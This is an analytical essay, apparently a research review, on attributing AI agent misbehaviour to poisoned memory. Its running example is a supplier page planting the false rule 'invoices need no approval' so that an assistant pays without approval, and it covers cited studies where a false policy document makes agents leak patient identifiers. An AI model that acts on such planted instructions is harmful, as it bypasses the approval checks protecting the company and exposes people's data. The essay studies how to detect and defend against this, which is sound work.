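The explanation need not involve any cue that only GPT-4o mini could detect. The summariser was instructed to "capture the key points and tone of the discussion", so it was supposed to pass on the hostility. One example summary in the paper mentions that the discussion has become heated. Any reader would understand this, but it contains no toxic language for a classifier to flag. To test for model-specific cues, researchers would have to give the same summaries to a different model, but Wang and colleagues always used the same model to write the summaries and read them.

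### Selecting on a score that the corruption affects

The gap includes only summaries that score below the threshold, and the first agent's hostility affects that score. Selecting summaries by that score can introduce what *The Trap of Trajectory* describes as collider bias, in which two independent causes of a variable become associated among cases selected by that variable.

For example, suppose half of the discussions are about heated topics. Later messages score 0.30 in these and 0.10 in the calm ones, whatever the first agent does. Every summary passes after a constructive first message, but only the summaries of calm discussions pass after a hostile one. Among the discussions whose summaries pass, the average score is then 0.10 after a hostile message and 0.20 after a constructive one. The gap is −0.10, although the true effect is zero.

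If a share q of the summaries fails in the hostile runs and none fails in the constructive runs, this selection can change the gap by at most q, because toxicity scores lie between 0 and 1. At the threshold of 0.5 no summaries failed, so the gap of 0.140 has no bias from this selection and is the difference between two averages.

Wang and colleagues also report that the gap stays near 0.14 for thresholds as low as 0.03, and that at least 99% of summaries pass at every threshold. The 99% figure can't be right for the hostile runs. If 99% of their summaries scored below 0.03 and the rest below 0.5, the average could not exceed 0.035, but it was 0.085. At least 12% of them must have scored above 0.03, which is enough for selection to matter.

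### How much came through memory

The 0.140 is not purely a memory effect, because the agents also saw the previous message, which in the hostile runs was often an insult. Wang and colleagues ran further versions that partly separate the two sources. In the next table, the mean shift is the difference in average toxicity between the hostile and constructive runs, over all messages except the first agent's. The last column is the toxicity score that 5% of the later messages in the hostile runs exceeded.

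| What the later agents saw | Mean shift | Gap | Top 5% of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous message only | 0.166 | – | 0.897 |
| Summary only | 0.012 | 0.097 | 0.678 |
| Summary and previous message | 0.168 | 0.140 | 0.931 |

With the summary alone, any difference must have come through memory. Both measures are positive in this case, but they differ by a factor of eight. Memory alone produces 69% of the two sources' combined effect when measured by the gap, but 7% when measured by the mean shift. Adding the summary to the previous message raises the mean shift by only 0.002.

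Wang and colleagues explain that the mean shift captures open hostility, the gap captures hidden influence, and harmless messages dilute the mean. But every summary also passed in the memory-only runs, so both measures are just differences in toxicity between hostile and constructive runs. They can differ only if they average over different messages.

Dilution doesn't seem enough to explain a mean shift of only 0.012. A chain has three later messages, so if the summary raised the toxicity of one by 0.097 and left the other two unchanged, the mean shift would be 0.032. The last column of the table also suggests a larger shift. If 5% of the messages scored at least 0.678, the hostile runs averaged at least 0.034. For a shift of 0.012, the constructive runs would have to average about 0.022, but they averaged about 0.001 in the paper's other experiments. One of the reported figures is therefore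 probably wrong, or the two measures cover different sets of messages in a way the paper doesn't describe. The 0.678 may be a copying error, because the same score appears for another version of the experiment.

The results support the claim that hostility can pass through a summary that a toxicity filter would accept, but they don't establish how much. The effect was much smaller in another model, Llama 3.1 8B, where the gap was 0.015 with a standard error of 0.008, although the mean shift was 0.130.

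Wang and colleagues could have used the material they already had to make a better estimate, by giving agents the hostile message with the summary from the constructive run, and the constructive message with the summary from the hostile run. This memory swap would have given the usual four averages. A second measure of toxicity would also have helped, because *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) shows that several measures of the same outcome can make an estimate more precise. Detoxify may also make more errors in the hostile runs, for example by giving a high score to an agent that quotes an insult to object to it.

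### Cleaning before or after summarising

The paper's main practical advice is to clean text before summarising it. Wang and colleagues compared four protections, all with a threshold of 0.5.

| Protection | Mean shift | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.168 | 0.140 |
| Rewrite the finished summary if it is toxic | 0.024 | 0.086 |
| Leave the summary unchanged if the new message is toxic | 0.041 | 0.103 |
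| Remove toxic messages before storing or summarising them | 0.003 | 0.0004 |
| Rewrite toxic messages before storing or summarising them | 0.007 | 0.0006 |

The protection applied before anything was stored nearly eliminated the gap, while the other two left most of it. Wang and colleagues conclude that cleaning a summary after it has been written can be too late.

The comparison doesn't quite test this. The filter on finished summaries rewrites only those that score above 0.5, and no summary scored that high in the runs without protection. The filter should therefore have changed nothing, and its results should have matched the first row apart from chance. The large fall in the mean shift suggests that these runs also differed in some other way. A fair test would rewrite every finished summary, whatever its score.

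The third row is more informative. According to the paper's formula, this protection keeps toxic messages out of the summary, so it acts before summarising, although the paper groups it with the protections that act afterwards. The gap was still 0.103, most likely because the agents could still read the hostile message. The protections in the last two rows clean both that message and the summary. Their success is good evidence for cleaning text at the source, but it may have little to do with the summary. To isolate the effect of whether cleaning happens before or after summarising, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with agents that see only the summary.

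The advice is still sensible, because a filter applied before the summary is written can examine the supplier's actual words and their source. A filter applied afterwards may find only "invoices need no approval", which looks like company policy.

### Measures learned from the same sessions

An analyst who doesn't know in advance which features of a summary matter may search the logs for them. Egami and colleagues show that using the same logs to estimate the effect then causes problems.

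They describe an experiment with four people. The first two would write about a candidate's morals if treated and about taxes if untreated. The other two would write about polarisation if treated and about immigration if untreated. When the first two people get the treatment, the researcher sees texts about morals and immigration, and creates two categories. When the first and third get it, all four topics appear, and the researcher creates four. How the researcher codes one person's text therefore depends on who else got the treatment. This violates the assumption of no interference between runs, even if the people never meet. An analyst who reads the assistant's summaries and then decides what counts as corrupted creates the same dependence.

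The analyst can also mistake chance for an effect. Suppose the analyst checks 200 phrases to see which ones predict unapproved payment among sessions with the same page, and none has any real influence. About ten will pass a test at the 5% level anyway. If the analyst makes the strongest one the mediator and measures its effect on the same sessions, it will seem to have a real effect. A classifier trained to predict payment from the summaries has the same flaw, because it partly learns chance patterns in its training sessions.

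Egami and colleagues recommend splitting the data. The analyst develops the measure on one part, trying as many versions as necessary, then stops changing it and uses the other part once to estimate the effect. They suggest equal halves as a default, though a larger first part allows a better measure and a larger second part gives a more precise estimate. *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (2021) uses every document for estimation by swapping the halves and averaging the two results. But if the halves lead to different measures, the average no longer describes the effect of any one feature.

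With agents, the company should put all summaries from the same task or customer in the same half of the data. Two summaries of the same task, or two versions of one running summary, share much of their wording, so if they end up in different halves, the estimate is no longer independent of the search. Splitting does not address hidden causes, such as the hurried employee, or features of the summary that the measure leaves out.

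### Embeddings and memories nobody can read

An analyst can also replace each summary with an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text. Veitch, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*, asked whether labelling a Reddit post's author as male affects the post's score. The author's gender may also affect the topic and tone of the post, so the text is a mediator, just as the summary mediates the effect of the supplier page. Adjusting for every word would make the estimate far too imprecise, so they trained embeddings to predict both the label and the score, and adjusted for the embeddings instead.

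They prove that this is enough if adjusting for the full text would have been enough and the embedding keeps all the text's information about either the outcome or the treatment. In practice, an embedding keeps that information only approximately. An embedding that identifies the treatment too well also leaves no comparable sessions, which is the positivity problem again. Their "natural direct effect" holds the text as it would be with the treatment, so for the supplier page it corresponds to the total direct effect of 0.44, not the pure direct effect of 0.28.

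*MediEncoder* (2026) compresses high-dimensional mediators with a neural network and had lower errors than competing methods in simulations. The learned mediators may be hard to interpret, and the method still assumes that the mediator and outcome have no unmeasured common cause. *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) uses the internal representation of the open-source model that generated the text, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate a separate one. A company that uses a hosted model to write memories can't access that representation.

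In other cases the memory is unreadable, for example if an agent stores compressed internal states of the model instead of text. The company can still swap memories to measure how much of the effect passes through them, just as Vig and colleagues could swap the values of neurons without knowing what they meant. But it can't confirm that the corrupted memory contains the false rule, write a matched version without that rule, or see whether the swapped state fits its new setting. Editing the numbers directly is risky because, as Wibisono and Wang point out, an arbitrary vector may not correspond to any coherent text.

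Many memory systems store entries as text and use embeddings only to search them. People can read these entries, but an analyst who replaces an entry's text also has to replace its embedding. Otherwise the search will keep ranking the new entry by the content of the old one.

### Rewriting the summary again and again

The memory writer may revise a running summary many times between Monday and Thursday. Du calls the gradual loss of detail "summarisation drift". In one of Du's examples, an agent condenses a 350-turn history at least three times within a week, leaving a generic version that fails in unusual cases.

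Qualifications can easily be lost when a model repeatedly rewrites a summary. "The supplier says its invoices need no approval" might become "supplier invoices need no approval" in the next version and "invoices need no approval" in the one after that. Each change looks minor, but the final rule applies to every supplier. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* identifies this loss of conditions as one of three ways such memories go wrong. The others are grouping experiences that don't belong together and fitting lessons too closely to a narrow set of cases.

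The paper's clearest experiment used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. The model then saw the correct solutions and summarised them into lessons. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote the lessons in one pass over the whole set, but its accuracy fell to about 53% by the tenth round when it updated them after each puzzle. (The abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the body of the paper reports it as the accuracy.) The correct solutions were available throughout, so the drop came from rewriting the lessons.

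The decline also occurred when different models wrote and read the memory. In another experiment, GPT-5.4 built the memory, GPT-5-nano kept updating it, and it became less useful to three different Qwen models. Stronger models were affected too. Four coding agents that managed their own memory all improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 went from 78% without memory to a peak of 80% and then fell to 68%, while Claude Sonnet 5 went from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%.

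In mediation analysis, the effect of a summary depends on its age and on how the writer produced it. Summarising the same sessions in a different order or in different batches leads to different memories. A swap right after Monday's session may therefore give a different result from one made ten updates later. Clean summaries also drift, so two clean runs will diverge over time. The company should measure the noise floor at the same age as the summaries it is comparing, or it may attribute ordinary drift to the corrupted page.

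Keeping the raw record of each session alongside the summary would solve several of these problems. The memory writer could build each new summary from the original records rather than its own previous summary, the method that preserved GPT-5.4's accuracy on the 19 puzzles. An analyst could trace a sentence in the summary to its source, or have the writer summarise the session again with a clean page in place of the corrupted one. Raw records also seem to help the agents. In a longer series of similar puzzles, agents that could choose whether to keep raw records or condense them were about twice as accurate as agents that always had to condense.

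The records grow without limit, however, and they contain the supplier's false claim word for word. If the assistant can search them, they add another path from the page to the payment, and cleaning the summary will not block it. For the analysis, it is safer to store the records where the assistant can't read them and remove the corrupted page from them before the memory writer uses them again.

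## Finding the cause of a single incident

The effects so far are all averages over many sessions, but after an incident a company usually has one session and one payment to explain. Suppose the assistant has paid an invoice without approval, and its logged context window contained both the false note and the corrupted page. The company knows from memory swaps that the assistant, given this page, pays without approval in 90% of runs with the false note and 30% of runs without it. The note therefore raises the rate by 60 percentage points on average. But the assistant would have made some of these payments without the note, and the company can't tell from the average whether this payment was one of them.

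### The probability of necessity

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity (PN) as the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without a cause, given that both did occur. With the corrupted page in every run, the PN of the note is

PN = P(Y(1, 0) = 0 | M = 1, Y = 1),

where Y(1, 0) is what the assistant would do with the corrupted page and no false note. Each run belongs to one of four types:

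| With the note | Without the note | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pays without approval | Pays without approval | a |
| Pays without approval | Asks for approval | b |
| Asks for approval | Pays without approval | c |
| Asks for approval | Asks for approval | d |

The two payment rates require a + b = 0.90 and a + c = 0.30. The four shares add up to 1 and none is negative, so b must be between 0.60 and 0.70. PN is b / 0.90, which is between 0.67 and 0.78. In general, if p₁ and p₀ are the rates with and without the cause,

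max{0, p₁ − p₀} / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min{p₁, 1 − p₀} / p₁.

The bounds assume no confounding between the note and the payment. Swapping the memory ensures this. More runs would make the two rates more precise, but the range would remain because PN also depends on how often the note prevents a payment. PN is 0.67 if the note never prevents one and 0.78 if it prevents one in 10% of runs, for example because its blunt wording makes the assistant suspicious.

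Courts have often treated a doubling of risk as the test of legal responsibility. Tian and Pearl point out that this is a cautious reading of "more probable than not". Without confounding, a risk ratio above 2 guarantees that PN exceeds one half, but PN can also exceed one half when the ratio is smaller. Here the note triples the risk, so it meets the courts' test.

The page may also have been necessary for the same payment. When the false note is present, the corrupted page raises the payment rate from 0.42 to 0.90, so the page's PN is between 0.53 and 0.64. The PNs of the page and the note add up to at least 1.2, so at least 20% of these payments needed both, and the PNs can't be read as shares of the blame.

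Knowing more about the incident can change the answer considerably. In the earlier example, a provider secretly serves two model versions. The note raises the payment rate from 0.10 to 1.00 in version A and from 0.50 to 0.80 in version B. If version A made the payment, the note's PN is 0.90. If version B made it, the PN is between 0.38 and 0.63, and the note may well have made no difference. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops ways to tighten such bounds when an analyst knows only part of the causal graph.

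Ordinary logs alone place no limit on PN. In the earlier example of hurried employees, the assistant ignored its notes, yet it paid without approval in 50% of the logged sessions with the false note and 25% of those without it. The formula for the lower bound would give 0.50. If we assume that the note never prevents a payment, Tian and Pearl's correction for confounding adds

[P(Y = 1 | M = 0) − P(Y(1, 0) = 1)] / P(M = 1, Y = 1).

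In an experiment where no session has a false note, the assistant would pay in 40% of sessions. In the logs, 30% of sessions have both the note and a payment. The correction is therefore (0.25 − 0.40) / 0.30 = −0.50, which brings PN to its correct value of zero.

### What the same seed can settle

The company might try to get a definite answer by restoring Thursday's session, deleting the note and rerunning the assistant with the same random seed. This gives one answer, but that answer depends on how the software turns random numbers into words.

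Suppose the assistant makes a single choice between paying and asking a manager. The software draws a number u between 0 and 1, then goes down the list of options, adding up their probabilities, and picks the option that takes the total above u. If paying is always listed first, the assistant pays when u is below 0.90 with the note and below 0.30 without it, so deleting the note prevents two thirds of the payments made with it. If the software instead lists the likelier option first, asking a manager comes first once the note is deleted. The assistant then pays only when u is 0.70 or more, so deleting the note prevents 78% of the payments.

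Both versions of the software produce the same payment rates of 90% and 30%, so counting ordinary runs can't distinguish them. But if u was 0.2 in the actual incident, removing the note prevents the payment in one version and not in the other. The result would therefore depend on the company's sampling software, and the company could easily mistake it for a fact about the note.

A more principled approach states the model of the noise openly. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, whose method reuses the noise behind an observed text, treats each word as the winner of a noisy contest:

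word = the v with the largest λ(v) + G(v),

where λ(v) is the model's score for word v and G(v) is a random number from a Gumbel distribution. Other noise models fit the same word probabilities, so this is still a choice. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) favours it partly for its stability. If a word had a 60% chance against one alternative and the change raises this to 70%, the word stays.

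*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the method always raises the probability of the word that occurred. In the two-option example, the chance of payment without the note is 30% in general but 33% for runs that paid with the note. PN is then 0.67, the bottom of the range. An analyst who uses this method therefore leans towards concluding that the payment would have happened without the note.

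Restoring the state of the session is more useful than restoring the seed. If the assistant pays in nearly all reruns of the restored session that include the note and in almost none that omit it, both bounds are close to 1 and the choice of noise model hardly matters.

### Replaying a session with one record altered

Two papers from November 2026, by overlapping teams, turn this into a routine test. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, apply it to the records an agent retrieves from memory. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, apply it to lessons that an agent has drawn from earlier tasks. The procedure is:

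1. Restore the recorded state from just before the agent acts, including its tools and files.
2. Have a language model neutralise one retrieved record, keeping the rest of its content.
3. Continue from that state to the end of the task, once with the original record and once with the neutralised one.
4. Compare what the agent does and how the two runs end.
5. Repeat, and keep the majority result.

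DriftGuard and ExpGuard both use three repeats. DriftGuard attaches four yes-or-no labels to each pair of runs: whether the agent's next action changed, whether a successful attack now failed, whether a policy violation disappeared, and whether a failed task now succeeded. ExpGuard uses only the attack and task labels, and leaves a label blank when it can't judge one of the outcomes. If neutralising "Supplier invoices: no approval needed" made the assistant ask a manager, DriftGuard would record a changed action and a removed violation.

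The two methods also neutralise records differently. DriftGuard removes only suspect instructions, while ExpGuard turns every instruction, good or bad, into a neutral description. ExpGuard might rewrite the supplier note as "An earlier session recorded that no approval was needed", which the assistant could still act on. The methods could give different results for the same note because each compares it with a different alternative.

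The labels for attacks, violations and tasks count changes in one direction only, so a record with no effect can look harmful by chance. Suppose the assistant pays without approval in 30% of runs whatever a certain record contains, and the two runs in a pair are independent. The payment will disappear after neutralisation in 0.30 × 0.70 = 21% of pairs. It will disappear in at least two of the three pairs in 11% of tests, and the record will look harmful in those tests. The average effect is zero, because the payment appears after neutralisation as often as it disappears. DriftGuard gives both runs in a pair the same seed, which reduces this problem for as long as the runs stay alike.

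Three repeats can also miss a real cause. If the runs are independent, a note that raises the payment rate from 30% to 90% would fail to get a majority in 31% of tests. A company can guard against both kinds of error by measuring the noise floor and running more than three repeats for any record it plans to name as a cause.

### Assumptions and discarded pairs

Pan and colleagues explicitly assume that neutralisation changes only the target record, that the runs do not affect each other, and that both runs start from a faithful copy of the same state. Chen and colleagues add that the judge must be right whenever it gives a verdict and that nobody may adjust the rules for rewriting and voting after seeing the outcomes.

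Under these conditions, Pan and colleagues prove that the replays identify the average labels "relative to the specified paired-replay model and retention rule". The replay model includes the shared seed, so the proof takes the noise model as given. Under the retention rule, DriftGuard discards a pair if the rewritten record still contains the suspect content or has lost useful content.

This rule tends to exclude records in which the harmful and useful parts are hard to separate. The paper doesn't report how many pairs were discarded. If the rule excluded 40% of harmful records, a detector that found 70% of the rest could find anywhere from 42% to 82% of all harmful records.

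Discarding pairs is worse if the decision depends on the outcome, which the proof allows. Suppose the page makes the assistant pay in 90% of runs and the record has no influence. If the runs are independent, the payment disappears in 9% of pairs and persists in 81%. A reviewer who sees it persist may decide that the rewrite failed. If the reviewer discards half of those pairs, the payment disappears in 15% of the remaining ones, which makes the record look more harmful. A company should therefore check each rewrite before it runs the assistant, and count every pair it discards.

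For each record, DriftGuard also keeps an example replay whose four labels all match the majority. Sometimes no replay matches. For example, three replays can each show a different two of three changes. Each change then appears in two of them, so the majority labels include all three changes even though no single replay showed all three.

### What a cheap predictor can claim

Replaying every retrieved record before every action would be too slow for daily use, so both teams train a small model to predict the replay labels from what is known before the agent acts. If the predicted risk is high, a language model rewrites the record before the agent sees it. The next table gives the ranges over the tested combinations. The two papers used different tests, so the columns don't show which method is better.

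| Result | DriftGuard | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Share of records that were harmful | 3–11% | 7–16% |
| Harmful records found when 10% of harmless ones are flagged | 48–73% | 69–76% |
| Successful attacks without protection | 20–77% | 45–72% |
| Successful attacks with protection | 3–6% | 9–27% |
| Added time per task | 1.5 seconds | 9.7 seconds |

This works well as protection, and tasks also succeeded more often, but it is much weaker as evidence about a particular record. On DriftGuard's hardest test, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, 4% of records were harmful. The predictor flagged 55% of those and 10% of the harmless ones, so about four in five flagged records were harmless.

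DriftGuard's scores also can't be read as probabilities, although Pan and colleagues prove that they could be with unlimited data and a good enough model. On one benchmark, 22% of the training records had a positive label for attacks, yet the cut-off that best separated harmful from harmless records was a score of 0.033. The score is the highest of four predicted probabilities, so if the scores were accurate, a record at the cut-off would have at most a 13% chance (4 × 0.033) of any harm, and DriftGuard would be flagging some records that were safer than average.

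Even a perfectly calibrated predictor estimates only how often harm would occur with the record and not without it. For the supplier note, this probability is at least 0.60. Once the payment has happened, the company needs the PN, the probability that the payment would not have happened without the note. Dividing 0.60 by the payment rate of 0.90 gives a PN of at least 0.67. The predictor's score would also be the same for every session that looked the same beforehand, whether or not the note mattered in it. A predictor can help a company decide which records to replay first, but the evidence has to come from the replay.

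### When removing one record changes nothing

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that changing a single record can't reveal interactions between records. Suppose the assistant retrieves two notes, A and B, that both contain the false rule. Either note alone might be enough to raise the payment rate, or the rate might rise only when both are present.

| | Either note is enough | Both notes are needed |
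|---|---|---|
| Payment rate with both notes | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| With A only | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| With B only | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| With neither | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Reduction from removing A | 0 | 0.60 |
| Reduction from removing B | 0 | 0.60 |
| Reduction from removing both | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Shapley value of each note | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If either of two notes is enough to cause the incident, an analyst who removes one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither caused it. The same happens with a note and a page that are each enough. Removing a source can also fail to reveal its effect if the agent then fetches the same rule from elsewhere, as GPT-5.1 did in Leong's experiment.

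Removing all the suspected records together avoids wrongly clearing a cause, but it shows only that the group contains one. *MemAudit* (2026) ranks memories by their influence and by how well they fit with the others, then deletes the most suspicious. In six tests with three models, this reduced attack success rates from as high as 70% to zero in five tests and 10% in the other. Deleting memories at random or by how often the agent retrieved them was only partly effective. The ranking therefore found memories that mattered to the attacks, but some of those deleted may have been harmless.

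The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, divides the joint effect among the records. It adds the records one at a time in every possible order and averages what each contributes when it arrives. If v(S) is the payment rate with the set of records S, the value of A in the example is

½ · [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ · [v(A and B) − v(B)].

If either note is enough, each note's value is ½ × 0.60 + ½ × 0 = 0.30. If both are needed, it is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.60 = 0.30. The values always add up to the whole effect, but they don't distinguish these two cases, which need different repairs. The company has to delete both notes if either is enough, but only one if both are needed.

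For the original page and note, the Shapley value assigns 0.50 to the note and 0.38 to the page. It splits their interaction of 0.20 equally, which is one more way to allocate the interaction.

The cost of these methods rises at very different rates:

| Method | Conditions with 4 records | Conditions with 20 records |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each record by itself | 5 | 21 |
| Also restore each record by itself to a clean memory | 10 | 42 |
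| Remove each record and each pair | 11 | 211 |
| Try every combination, as an exact Shapley value requires | 16 | 1,048,576 |

Each condition needs many runs. An analyst can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of the possible orders of the records instead of using every order. With 20 records, 100 orders and one run per step, this takes about 2,000 runs, and the standard error for each record could be as large as 0.1.

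Restoring records one at a time usually works better. In the two-note example it separates the two cases, because restoring a single note brings the payments back only if either note is enough on its own. It can still fail if any two of three notes are enough, because neither removing nor restoring a single note changes the outcome. Only a test of pairs would find them.

### Blaming the model for a false memory

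In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) compared attribution methods on a system of three agents that wrote reports from a shared memory. A false policy document in the memory led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that didn't belong in the reports. The researchers applied three existing methods to 64 such failures to find the cause.

The methods come from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, and each has a language model search the log for the mistake. Ahad and colleagues got these answers:

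| How the method reads the log | Answers in the 64 failures |
|---|---|
| All at once | 32 "memory", 32 "model" |
| By repeatedly choosing the half with the mistake | 64 "model" |
| Step by step | 64 "memory ambiguous" |

The 64 wrong answers in the middle row are the paper's main evidence that standard tools attribute failures to the model. As published, however, this method could not have identified memory as the cause, because all three methods return only an agent and a step. Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest action whose correction would turn failure into success, and a stored document takes no actions. By that definition, naming the agent that put the identifiers in the report is correct, even if a false document led it to do so.

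Ahad and colleagues must have adapted the methods, because one of them returned "memory" 32 times. They don't give the prompts or the list of permitted answers, so it is unclear whether the halving method could also have returned "memory". They also included no comparison group of failures caused by the model, so a method that always returned "memory" would have scored 100%.

The paper's p-value of 5 × 10⁻²² is not useful because it relies on an accuracy figure from a different task. It is the chance that a method that is right 53.5% of the time would give 64 wrong answers in a row, and 53.5% is the best accuracy that Zhang and colleagues found for naming the responsible agent.

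Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that an auditor who examines only the model can't distinguish a false memory from a misaligned model. The proof replaces the false document with harmless filler and treats the resulting logs as identical. But the paper defines the logs to include the text that the agents retrieved, so they would differ. The narrower claim that the agents' outputs alone can't distinguish the two is sound. In 59 of 65 cases, the main model's recorded reasoning cited the false document as its authority, so an auditor who read that reasoning would at least have known to check the document.

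### Finding the responsible entry

Ahad and colleagues' own method, counterfactual composition testing, first reruns the system three times to check that the harm recurs in at least two runs. It then removes memory entries one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and reruns the system three times after each removal. It attributes the harm to the first entry whose removal prevents it in at least two of the three runs.

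The researchers tried this in 25 scenarios with a false document. In one, the harm did not recur. In the other 24, the method found the responsible entry 21 times (87.5%), and it raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios. This is good evidence that rerunning works where reading the log fails. The exact success rate is less certain, because the scenarios used only eight different documents and the result comes from the sixth version of the experiment, the first to meet all the researchers' targets. Across the six versions, the success rate ranged from 76% to 84% of all 25 scenarios, and two versions raised a false alarm.

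The harmless scenarios were also an easy test, because the method stops at once if it finds no harm to explain. A harder test would use harm that comes from the model, to see whether the method wrongly identifies an entry as the cause. This can happen by chance. If the system misbehaves in 90% of runs with or without a given entry, removing that entry will still appear to stop the harm 2.8% of the time. With 20 such entries ahead of the real cause, the search would stop too early in 43% of cases. Rerunning the system many more times without the suspected entry would catch most of these mistakes.

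In the three scenarios where the method failed, one model kept adding patient identifiers after the researchers removed the false document. They attribute this to clinical vocabulary that had built up in earlier outputs. If so, either the document or the accumulated text was enough to cause the harm, so removing the document alone could not reveal its influence.

### Provenance and causation

Provenance records show where a memory came from, such as which session wrote it and which page that session had read. They are easy to keep and don't require rerunning anything, but like the traces in *MemoryDojo*, they don't show whether a memory affected what the agent did.

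Ahad and colleagues' results illustrate the gap. As a defence, they labelled every document from outside the organisation and removed instructions about data fields from labelled documents before the agents read them. The labels survived in all 55 demonstrations. The defence stopped the harm in all 24 financial demonstrations, but in the medical demonstrations with two of the models, the agents still included patient identifiers in 15 of 16. In those 15, the harm continued even though the researchers knew where the false document came from and had removed its instruction. They also warn that a summary can include content from an outside document but be labelled as internal.

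ExpGuard sensibly combines provenance with replays. Its predictor uses each lesson's provenance, including the actions and files behind it, while replays determine which lessons count as harmful. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the provenance links, the predictor became moderately worse at ranking harmful lessons above harmless ones. Provenance therefore helps predict which memories matter, though it can't establish that a particular memory did.

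To find the cause of the unapproved payment, the company can use provenance to list every retrieved note that traces back to the supplier's page. It can then neutralise all of them in a replay, restore them one at a time, and repeat both steps with a clean version of the page.
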